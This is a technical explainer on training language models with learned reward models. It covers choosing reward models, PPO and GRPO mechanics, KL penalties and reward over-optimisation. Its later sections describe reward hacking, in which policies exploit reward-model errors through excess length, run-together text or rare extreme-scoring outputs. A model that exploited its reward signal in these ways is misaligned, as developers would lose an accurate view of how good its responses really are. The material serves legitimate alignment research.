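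They tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, to stand in for true human preferences. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy's own responses. A sixth reward model ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. The table shows four of the six.

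| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's rankings, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in ArmoRM's score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. There were only six reward models, one of them deliberately extreme, so the negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful, but they do show that accuracy on other models' responses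 can be a poor predictor of how much the policy improves.

A useful reward model needs both accuracy and variance. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several policies, the best reward model depended on the policy. Training against the reward model with the highest variance always raised that model's own score the most, but it did not produce the largest gain in ArmoRM's score because the model was inaccurate.

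Measuring the variance takes little compute. A developer can put all the reward models on the same scale, sample ten responses to each of a few hundred prompts, and compare the spread of scores. The experiments above used RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the scores. GRPO usually does, which should weaken the problem but also amplifies noise in the scores.

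### Errors that are harmless or even helpful

Accuracy also treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why that can be misleading. A policy computes each response's probability from a number called a logit. In the simplest version of their analysis, training changes a response's logit at the rate

π(y|x) × [ r(x, y) − V ]

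where V is the policy's current average score. This means that two kinds of error do little harm. If a bad response has the wrong score but still scores below V, training continues to make it less likely. If the policy almost never produces a response, its score hardly matters.

Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and everything else −1. If the policy gives the mediocre response 20% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, its expected reward V is −0.62. The mediocre response's logit then rises at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, and the best one's at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The policy quickly moves towards the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model mistakenly gave that response −1, the policy would move straight towards the best one.

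Shang and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to obey two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both could teach the model both, though there were exceptions.

The researchers used these ideas to design a better accuracy measure. It does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. They tested it by training four small policies against each of 13 reward models, with three runs for each combination. The new measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

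### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, so developers can test its reasons as well as its verdicts. In one example from Lai and colleagues, a judge correctly prefers a kind reply to a clinical one, but only because the kind reply has bullet points. A policy trained against this judge could learn to add bullet points rather than to be kind.

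Lai and colleagues compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each judge. The reward rose in both runs, but on independent tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On HelpSteer3, the reasons were unsound for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

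They therefore proposed a fidelity score, which counts a verdict only if it is correct and its reasons match a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference explanations, using human comments where they existed, and also judged whether the reasons matched. On HelpSteer3, the correlation with the trained policy's average performance was 0.366 for label accuracy and 0.947 for fidelity. The difference was similar on the other two benchmarks.

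These correlations appear to rest on only seven judges, and most of the difference between the accuracy and fidelity correlations comes from one judge. The paper lists policy results for the other six, all versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. Among those six, the correlations on HelpSteer3 are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. The seventh judge, RRM-32B, had ordinary accuracy but gave very poor reasons, and the policy trained against it failed. That failure is a good reason to read a judge's explanations before using it, but there is still little evidence that fidelity generally predicts policy quality better than accuracy does.

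Small samples are a common weakness in this research. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts policy quality better than earlier tests of personal preferences. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ranking six models at random would give a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The benchmark's many test prompts allow a precise estimate of each reward model's accuracy, but they don't make up for having only six models.

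### A fair comparison of reward models

No low-compute test can reliably replace training, so a developer choosing between good reward models should try each one in a short run. The runs should use the same starting policy, prompts, algorithm, settings and number of updates, and differ only in the reward model. The reward models' scores also need a common scale, because otherwise the same KL penalty will restrain some policies more than others. An evaluator that played no part in the training then grades the resulting policies.

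Li and colleagues followed this pattern when they trained policies against their judges. All four judges used Gemma 3 12B, and every run started from the same policy and used the same HelpSteer3 prompts and number of steps. Code checked the policies' answers on IFEval, and GPT-5.5 graded their answers on Arena-Hard.

| Judge's training | Judge's average on seven benchmarks | Policy on IFEval | Policy on AlpacaEval 2 | Policy on Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
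|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge (starting policy) | – | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Verdicts only | 67.44 | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| Verdicts and agreement with human reasons | 66.60 | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| Verdicts and predicted similarity to human critiques | 67.21 | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| Verdicts and key points | 70.32 | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

The judge trained with key points did best on every measure. The other three judges improved the policy's writing but slightly lowered its IFEval score. A developer who tested only writing would have missed that drop. The differences among those three are too small to rank them. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the gap between 83.73 and 83.55 is a single prompt.

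The paper reports one result per judge, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between repeated runs. A developer with a larger budget should train at least three policies per reward model, with different random seeds. It also helps to save checkpoints throughout each run. Razin and colleagues found that training on some imperfect reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores for the first couple of passes over the prompts, but the gains levelled off sooner in longer training.

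## Fine-tuning the language model against the reward model

Once developers have chosen a reward model, they start reinforcement learning, which repeats one short cycle of generating responses, scoring them and updating the policy. The goal is the policy with the highest value of

J = average score − β × KL divergence from the reference model

where the average covers the training prompts and the policy's own responses to them.

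### One training step

1. **Sample prompts.** The training code draws a batch of prompts. Huang and colleagues had 116,722 prompts and wanted a million rollouts, so they reshuffled the set each time it ran out, and each prompt came up eight or nine times.
2. **Generate rollouts.** The policy writes one response to each prompt for PPO, or a group of responses for GRPO. It picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, because it can learn only from responses that differ.
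3. **Score the rollouts.** The reward model gives each prompt and response a number.
4. **Subtract the KL penalty.** The code runs each rollout through the reference model and compares the probabilities that the two models give to every token.
5. **Compute advantages.** An advantage measures how much better a rollout, or a single token in it, turned out than a baseline.
6. **Update the policy.** The update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

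Suppose the reward model gives a response a score of 2.0. For each token, the code subtracts the log-probability under the reference model from the log-probability under the policy, and the differences add up to 12 nats. With β = 0.05, the reward is

2.0 − 0.05 × 12 = 1.4

A response that scored only 1.7 but had a summed log-ratio of 4 nats would get 1.5 and come out ahead.

Twelve nats means that the policy is about 163,000 times as likely as the reference model to write that exact response. Over 50 tokens, this takes only a 27% increase in the probability of each token. The sum can be negative for a single response, which then earns a small bonus, but the average over many responses has to be zero or more.

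### How PPO computes advantages

PPO works token by token. The reward model's score counts as a reward at the last token, and every token pays its own share of the KL penalty. A value model, trained alongside the policy, predicts at each point how much reward is still to come. The code then computes how far each token changed the outlook:

δ_t = reward at token t + V_(t+1) − V_t

where V_t is the prediction before token t and V_(t+1) the prediction after it. Suppose that the value model predicts 0.8 in the middle of a summary, and 0.3 after the policy writes the wrong name. Ignoring the KL penalty, δ is −0.5, so the policy learns to avoid that name even if the rest of the summary is good.

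The advantage of a token also includes later changes, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

Huang and colleagues used λ = 0.95. At this setting, the value model's prediction error at the last token of a 53-token summary gets only 7% weight in the first token's advantage estimate, so what the policy learns about its opening words depends largely on the value model.

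PPO usually makes several updates from each batch, and after the first one the policy differs from the version that generated the rollouts. PPO therefore clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, which removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%, the incentive to raise it ends at 12%. Rane and colleagues point out that the probability can still go past this limit, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. The separate KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model from the start of the run, rather than the version that generated the batch.

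### How GRPO computes advantages

GRPO has no value model. It compares each rollout with the others from the same prompt:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a wrong name in an otherwise excellent summary becomes more likely along with the rest of it. Over many rollouts, such errors should average out.

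In GRPO, the KL penalty is usually a separate term in the loss, not part of the reward, so its coefficient is hard to compare with PPO's. Doubling every reward-model score makes the penalty relatively weaker in PPO but not in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which also doubles.

The table shows how three projects set up this stage. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the last one, the successor to Nemotron-Cascade. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and values below 1 favour likely tokens.

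| | Huang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO | GRPO |
| Reward model | Scalar, same size as the policy | Scalar, 72 billion parameters | Generative, 235 billion parameters |
| Prompts × rollouts per batch | 512 × 1 | 128 × 8 | 128 × 16 |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Updates per batch | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
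| KL coefficient | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Batches | About 1,950 | About 800 | About 30 |

NVIDIA makes a single update per batch in its two projects, so the probability ratio is exactly 1 and clipping never takes effect. It reports that this makes training more stable.

### Which models have to be in memory

PPO involves four models and GRPO three, or two if the developer drops the KL penalty. With the common Adam optimiser, a model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and running averages, compared with 2 bytes for a frozen model. The last row gives rough memory totals if every model has 7 billion parameters, excluding the memory needed to generate text.

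| Model | State | PPO | GRPO | GRPO without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | In training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value model | In training | Yes | No | No |
| Reference model | Frozen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward model | Frozen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approximate memory | | 252 GB | 140 GB | 126 GB |

For their 6.9-billion-parameter runs, Huang and colleagues moved the two frozen models out of GPU memory and into the computer's main memory.

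### Starting the value model

Huang and colleagues initialized the value model as a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI had done. A value model that starts from scratch gives poor baselines at first, so the policy's early updates are partly noise and can damage the policy before the baselines improve.

However, an ordinary reward model does this job well only at the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested reward models on the first half of each response. They picked the better response 48–60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 84–94% when given whole responses. The copy therefore starts with useful internal features but has to learn nearly all its mid-response predictions during the run.

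Nikulkov at Meta added two terms to the reward model's loss that train the model to predict the final score at every token. This raised its accuracy on half-finished responses to as much as 88.9% without lowering its accuracy on complete ones. One model could then serve as both the reward model and the value model in PPO, which cut peak GPU memory by 27% and time per step by 19% without making the policy worse.

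### Responses that never end

A response that hits the length limit has no end-of-text token, so a scalar reward model cannot give it a proper score. Huang and colleagues gave every such response a fixed score of −1. This works only if −1 is a bad score in that run. Their largest reward model scored two sample summaries from a small SFT model at −3.4 and −4.0. If a policy started at that level, a score of −1 would reward it for running to the length limit. A developer can avoid this by first scoring a few hundred of the SFT model's responses and then setting the penalty below nearly all of those scores.

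Wang and colleagues instead passed unfinished responses to the reward model unchanged. These usually scored low because the reward model had never trained on incomplete reasoning, but a reward model won't necessarily give unfamiliar text a low score.

Another option is to leave unfinished rollouts out of the update, which Chang and colleagues did in Rufus-Air's reasoning and coding stages. This gives the policy no penalty for reaching the length limit and can waste many rollouts. In the coding stage, 11–28% of rollouts in each batch hit the 64,000-token limit. Doubling the limit cut that to less than 0.1%, and the reward started rising again. The share of unfinished rollouts is easy to track, and a rise is an early sign of trouble under any of these rules.

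### Length penalties

Finished responses also tend to get longer, because reward models and the people who label their data often favour length. Huang and colleagues' best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, as judged by GPT-3.5, but its summaries were also longer than the SFT model's. When they compared summaries of similar length, PPO still won at every length, so length alone did not explain the gain.

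A length penalty should shorten responses without rewarding very short, poor ones. In Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, the penalty was zero up to the length of the shortest correct rollout in the group and then rose to a cap. That rule requires knowing which rollouts are correct, which a learned reward does not provide. Yang and colleagues adjusted the reward for length and added a bonus for brevity that only good responses could earn.

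### Reward scale and outliers

Some PPO code divides each batch's rewards by their standard deviation to keep their scale steady. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the resulting summaries had a lower win rate with GPT-3.5 as the judge. They were also shorter, and summaries of equal length did about equally well with or without the scaling. The difference was therefore mostly an effect of length, which the overall win rate alone would not have shown.

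Bradley–Terry scores have no upper or lower limit, so a single extreme score can dominate a group. Wang and colleagues created such outliers on purpose by setting the reward to the lowest score in the batch minus 10 whenever a response to an English prompt contained words in another language. Suppose seven rollouts score from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5 and an eighth gets −10. Without the eighth, the best and worst of the seven would have advantages of 1.39 and −1.39. With it, their advantages are 0.70 and about −0.01, so the policy learns hardly anything about which of the seven was bad. That may be acceptable when the aim is to eliminate a rare fault, but accidental outliers have the same effect. One remedy is to pass the normalised rewards through the tanh function, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1.

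### The strength of the KL penalty

The right value of β depends on the reward model as much as on the policy. Two of the four smallest policies that Huang and colleagues trained drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from their reward, but their scores rose by more than that, so these were the most successful runs by the training objective. However, the policies had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces, and their summaries beat human-written ones in less than 20% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5.

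More reliable reward models need a smaller KL penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that a 70-billion-parameter reward model worked well at lower penalties than a 13-billion-parameter one. A penalty can also protect abilities that the reward model does not measure. Yang and colleagues used one for this reason, even though their judge was very large and the run very short.

### Matching chat templates

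A chat template is the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply, and each family of models has its own. If the policy and the reward model come from different families, passing the policy's raw output to the reward model gives it a format it wasn't trained on. The run won't crash, but the scores will be less accurate than the reward model's test results suggest. Wang and colleagues therefore drop the reasoning before the final answer and wrap the question and answer in the reward model's own template. A developer can check this step by running some held-out preference pairs through the training code and comparing the scores with those from the earlier tests.

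Converting the policy's rollouts to text and back can produce different tokens, and reapplying the template to a long conversation can silently change earlier turns. Chang and colleagues therefore pass the original token IDs straight to the training code. At the first update, the policy is identical to the reference model and to the version that generated the rollouts, so the KL divergence should be almost exactly 0 and every probability ratio almost exactly 1. Anything else points to a bug or to a mismatch between the generation and training software.

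### Rescuing an unstable run

When early runs collapsed, Wang and colleagues used a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and the tanh function described above. They also switched from a token-level loss to a sequence-level loss, which curbed the growth in response length. A token-level loss averages over all tokens in the batch, so a response of 900 tokens counts nine times as much as one of 100. A sequence-level loss first averages within each response, so both count equally.

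The table gives the best checkpoint before each run collapsed. The style-controlled score adjusts Arena-Hard results for features such as length and formatting.

| Reward model | Measures | Step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7 billion | KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
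| 7 billion | KL penalty, sequence-level loss, tanh | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72 billion | All three | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| 72 billion | None | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

With the smaller reward model, the number of usable steps rose from 350 to 950. All three runs had the KL penalty, so the increase came from the other two measures. However, the last 400 steps did not clearly improve the policy. The plain Arena-Hard score rose by 2.1 points, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8, so part of the gain probably came from style.

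With the larger reward model, the measures were unnecessary, and the run without them did slightly better. The two halves of the table use different policies, which explains most of the score gap between them and means that reward-model size may not be the only reason for the difference in stability. A separate experiment trained the same policy against each reward model. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its scores largely by writing longer responses. Response length stayed much steadier with the 72-billion-parameter one, and final accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 3 points higher. Wang and colleagues recommend using the three measures only when a run shows signs of instability.

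### Dividing by the standard deviation

One of GRPO's own steps can make a noisy reward worse. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise:

r_i = f_i + ε_i

Dividing by the standard deviation does little harm when the rollouts for a prompt differ a lot in quality, because f then accounts for most of the spread in rewards. If the rollouts are all equally good, the spread is only noise, and the division scales it up to the size of a real difference. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 become advantages of −1, 0 and 1, and so do rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, an example from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

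The effect is strongest when one rollout stands out. If k of G rollouts succeed and all the successes beat the failures by the same margin, each success gets an advantage of

√[ (G − k)(G − 1) / (kG) ]

Because the margin cancels out, a lone success among 16 rollouts always gets the same advantage, 3.75. This is nearly four times the advantage each success gets when half the group succeeds.

This probably explains why training went better without the division in Rufus-Air's search stage. Chang and colleagues had deliberately kept hard questions, so lone successes were common. Their LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, gave partial credit and sometimes gave the same answer different grades. With the division, the policy's token choices became random faster, with no corresponding gain on held-out questions.

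That judge compared answers with known correct ones, so the result does not directly concern a reward model trained on preferences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tested a Bradley–Terry-style reward and found that dropping the division improved the quality and variety of responses. Dropping it made little difference when the rewards were exact.

One reason to keep the division is that it stops prompts with widely spread rewards from dominating the update, which makes training steadier (*Noise-corrected GRPO*, 2025). *GDPO* (2026) tested removing it in a tool-calling task with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format. A small model trained with standard GRPO used the right format 76% of the time. Without the division, the figure averaged 0% over five runs, although the reward for correct calls rose.

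For a single learned reward, the evidence favours leaving out the division unless the reward model is very reliable. Nemotron-Cascade kept it and trained without trouble against a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Without the division, the size of the updates depends on the scale of the scores, so the developer has to control it in some other way. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* multiplies every advantage by 6.

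### What reinforcement learning adds to the same preference pairs

A developer with preference pairs could skip this whole stage and use DPO. Its loss is the same as the reward model's, except that the score of a response is

β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

DPO takes much less compute because it involves no rollouts. But with β = 0.05, a gap of 1 between two responses' scores requires their log-probability ratio to change by 20 nats.

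*Unpacking DPO and PPO* made the fullest comparison of the two methods in 2024. It trained the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model with both methods on each of five preference datasets. PPO's average score over six categories of tests was higher than DPO's on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points overall.

| Category | PPO's average advantage over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
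| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

Some of these averages depend on one dataset. On Chatbot Arena conversations, PPO scored 12 points higher than DPO on safety, and on the other four datasets it scored slightly lower on average. The coding advantage is more convincing because it appeared on all five. The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm, since DPO's own average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. PPO also came out ahead with a newer 8-billion-parameter model, by 64.9 to 64.1. (One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better there, but its table shows the opposite.)

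Another advantage of reinforcement learning is that it can use prompts without labels. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PPO raised accuracy on the test questions from 46% to 62%. Unfamiliar prompts were less useful with weaker reward models.

Later results suggest that PPO's lead depends on the reward model. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, PPO with well-matched reward models only tied with DPO, even though the researchers counted the best checkpoint of each PPO run. With poorly matched reward models built on Llama Instruct, PPO did clearly worse than DPO despite needing more compute.

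A good reward model seems to learn more than DPO from the same pairs. Like Huang and colleagues, Nikulkov found that DPO's implied scores were less accurate than a reward model's at every model size. The gap was 5.7 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 10.9 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. If that pattern holds for other datasets, the case for a separate reward model gets stronger as models grow.

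Rollouts in this stage take a lot of compute, and Yang and colleagues found a quicker way to transfer what a policy has learned from them to another model. They trained a model to match the token probabilities of several specialised teachers on the model's own rollouts. After 52 steps, it scored 85.5 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2 and 71.0 on creative writing. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 160 steps to reach 80.7 and 71.2. But one of the teachers had itself been trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, so the method still depended on the slower stage.

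## When the reward keeps rising and quality falls

During reinforcement learning, the reward model's score can keep rising long after the responses have stopped improving. This over-optimisation has two main causes. Selecting high-scoring responses also favours those that the reward model has mistakenly scored too highly, and training gradually changes the responses until the reward model can no longer score them accurately.

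### Selecting the reward model's errors

Best-of-n sampling shows the effect of selection without any training. Suppose 16 responses to a prompt are equally good, and each score contains a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 16 errors averages 1.77, so the selected response scores about 1.77 points above the average even though it is no better than the other 15.

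Real responses do differ in quality. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores 2.50 points above the average, of which 1.25 points are real improvement and 1.25 are luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent, normally distributed errors. The real share of the gain is

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

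This share stays the same however high the score goes. Such errors make the reward model overestimate the improvement, but quality still rises whenever the score does, so these errors cannot explain why quality eventually falls.

### Moving away from familiar responses

The reward model learned from responses that the SFT model or similar models wrote, and reinforcement learning moves the policy's responses away from those. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. The policy then keeps making its answers longer after the extra text has stopped being useful.

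Stiennon and colleagues measured a reward model's bias toward longer summaries by asking labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. This bias does little harm while summaries are of ordinary length, but it rewards the policy for lengthening them.

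"Learning to summarize from human feedback" trained policies against an early reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, then had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's ratings fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Optimising for ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, had the same problem, and in a best-of-n test quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward.

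In the two failed runs of Huang and colleagues, the responses became strange. One summary began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The reward model had probably seen almost no text like this in training. The problem was not visible in the reward curves, although the KL divergence was unusually high. All the runs used the same settings with different random seeds, so one successful run is weak evidence that a recipe is safe.

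### The rise and fall as a formula

Tracing the whole curve with human ratings would take a huge number of labels. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people:

1. The gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for validation.
2. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels.
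3. The researchers optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.
4. The gold model scored the results. It defines quality in this experiment, so the true score of every response is known.

They related the gold score to d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n:

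KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The square root is a natural choice because the highest of n draws from a normal distribution grows roughly in proportion to the square root of log n. Measured from the starting policy's average, the gold score R fits

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how much the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues fit both separately for each method and attribute the β term mostly to failures on unfamiliar responses.

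Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so

d = α / 2β, where R = α² / 4β

For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak for best-of-n is at d = 1.67, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.78 nats, or n of about 43.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
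| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 180,000 | 11.10 | 3.33 | 0.00 |

The response that the reward model scores highest out of 180,000 is, on average, no better than one picked at random. Choosing from 16 responses would have given 96% of the best possible gain.

With the same two numbers, the reinforcement learning formula would put the peak at d = 10.3, or 106 nats. The peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 would move it to 403 nats, so a curve fitted to the early part of a run can't reliably predict when the run should stop.

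The formulas also imply that stopping too early sacrifices less of the gain than stopping too late. In the reinforcement learning formula, whatever the values of α and β, a run that stops at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence ends with 85% of the peak gain, and one that continues to four times the peak's divergence ends with 61%. For best-of-n, the figures are 75% and zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very early in training.

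PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence does not put the two methods on a common scale. Their curves looked much more alike when compared by proxy score, although PPO reached a higher peak. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### What later work confirmed and qualified

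The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO and measured quality by GPT-4 win rate. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in d, which Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that the formula's logarithm is correct. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

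Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Above that, new comparisons helped, but four passes over the same data gave no higher gold score than one pass.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes such a rule. Its experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. It also fitted significantly better than growth in proportion to log M for the two larger proxies, trained on noiseless labels, but the two fits were indistinguishable for the smallest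 proxy.

They also prove an upper limit in a simplified model where response quality is normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further does not raise the limit. More data justifies moving only slightly further from the reference model. If p is 1, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the limit by about 8%.

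Aouad and colleagues chose or reweighted responses from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt rather than training policies with reinforcement learning, so their result is more about selection than training. The pool size limits best-of-n to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. PPO needs much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so log(pM) is not a stopping point for a PPO run. The number of training prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, from 2 to 1,000, so some of the gain may have come from more varied prompts.

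### Heavy-tailed errors

The limit above relies on extreme scores being very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are not. A distribution is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn a very high average reward while staying very close to the reference model and being no more useful than it.

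For example, suppose that under the reference model a response's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the reference model. Producing scores above a million once in 100,000 responses gives the same gain with a divergence of just 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy could gain more than 0.55 points with a divergence of 0.15 nats.

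If the extreme scores are errors, the KL penalty does little to prevent the policy from exploiting them. The theorem proves only that policies that exploit these errors exist, and Kwa and colleagues stress that whether training produces one depends on how the run goes.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores on ordinary text from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, the larger reward model, would score unusually highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

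Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty makes quality rise without limit. Gao and colleagues found that quality fell instead, so at least one of those conditions probably failed in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent of quality.

A scorer can fail this way even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. Imagine that quality has a standard deviation of 1, and that the scorer is exact except on responses within 1 point of the average, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses with lucky errors. However extreme the score, their average quality approaches 1 and goes no higher. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection still favours the better responses within the middle band.)

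### Comparing the remedies

When the reward model stays fixed, each remedy deals with only part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Damage after the peak | A low peak |
| KL penalty | Rapid movement towards unfamiliar responses | Errors close to the reference model, or heavy-tailed ones |
| Ensemble of reward models | Errors that differ between the models | Errors that all the models share |
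| Bounded or reshaped reward | Extreme scores that dominate training | Wrong rankings |
| Discounting fragile scores | Updates that a slightly different reward model would reverse | Confident errors |
| Larger reward model or more data | Errors from limited capacity or too few comparisons | Mistakes that labellers share |

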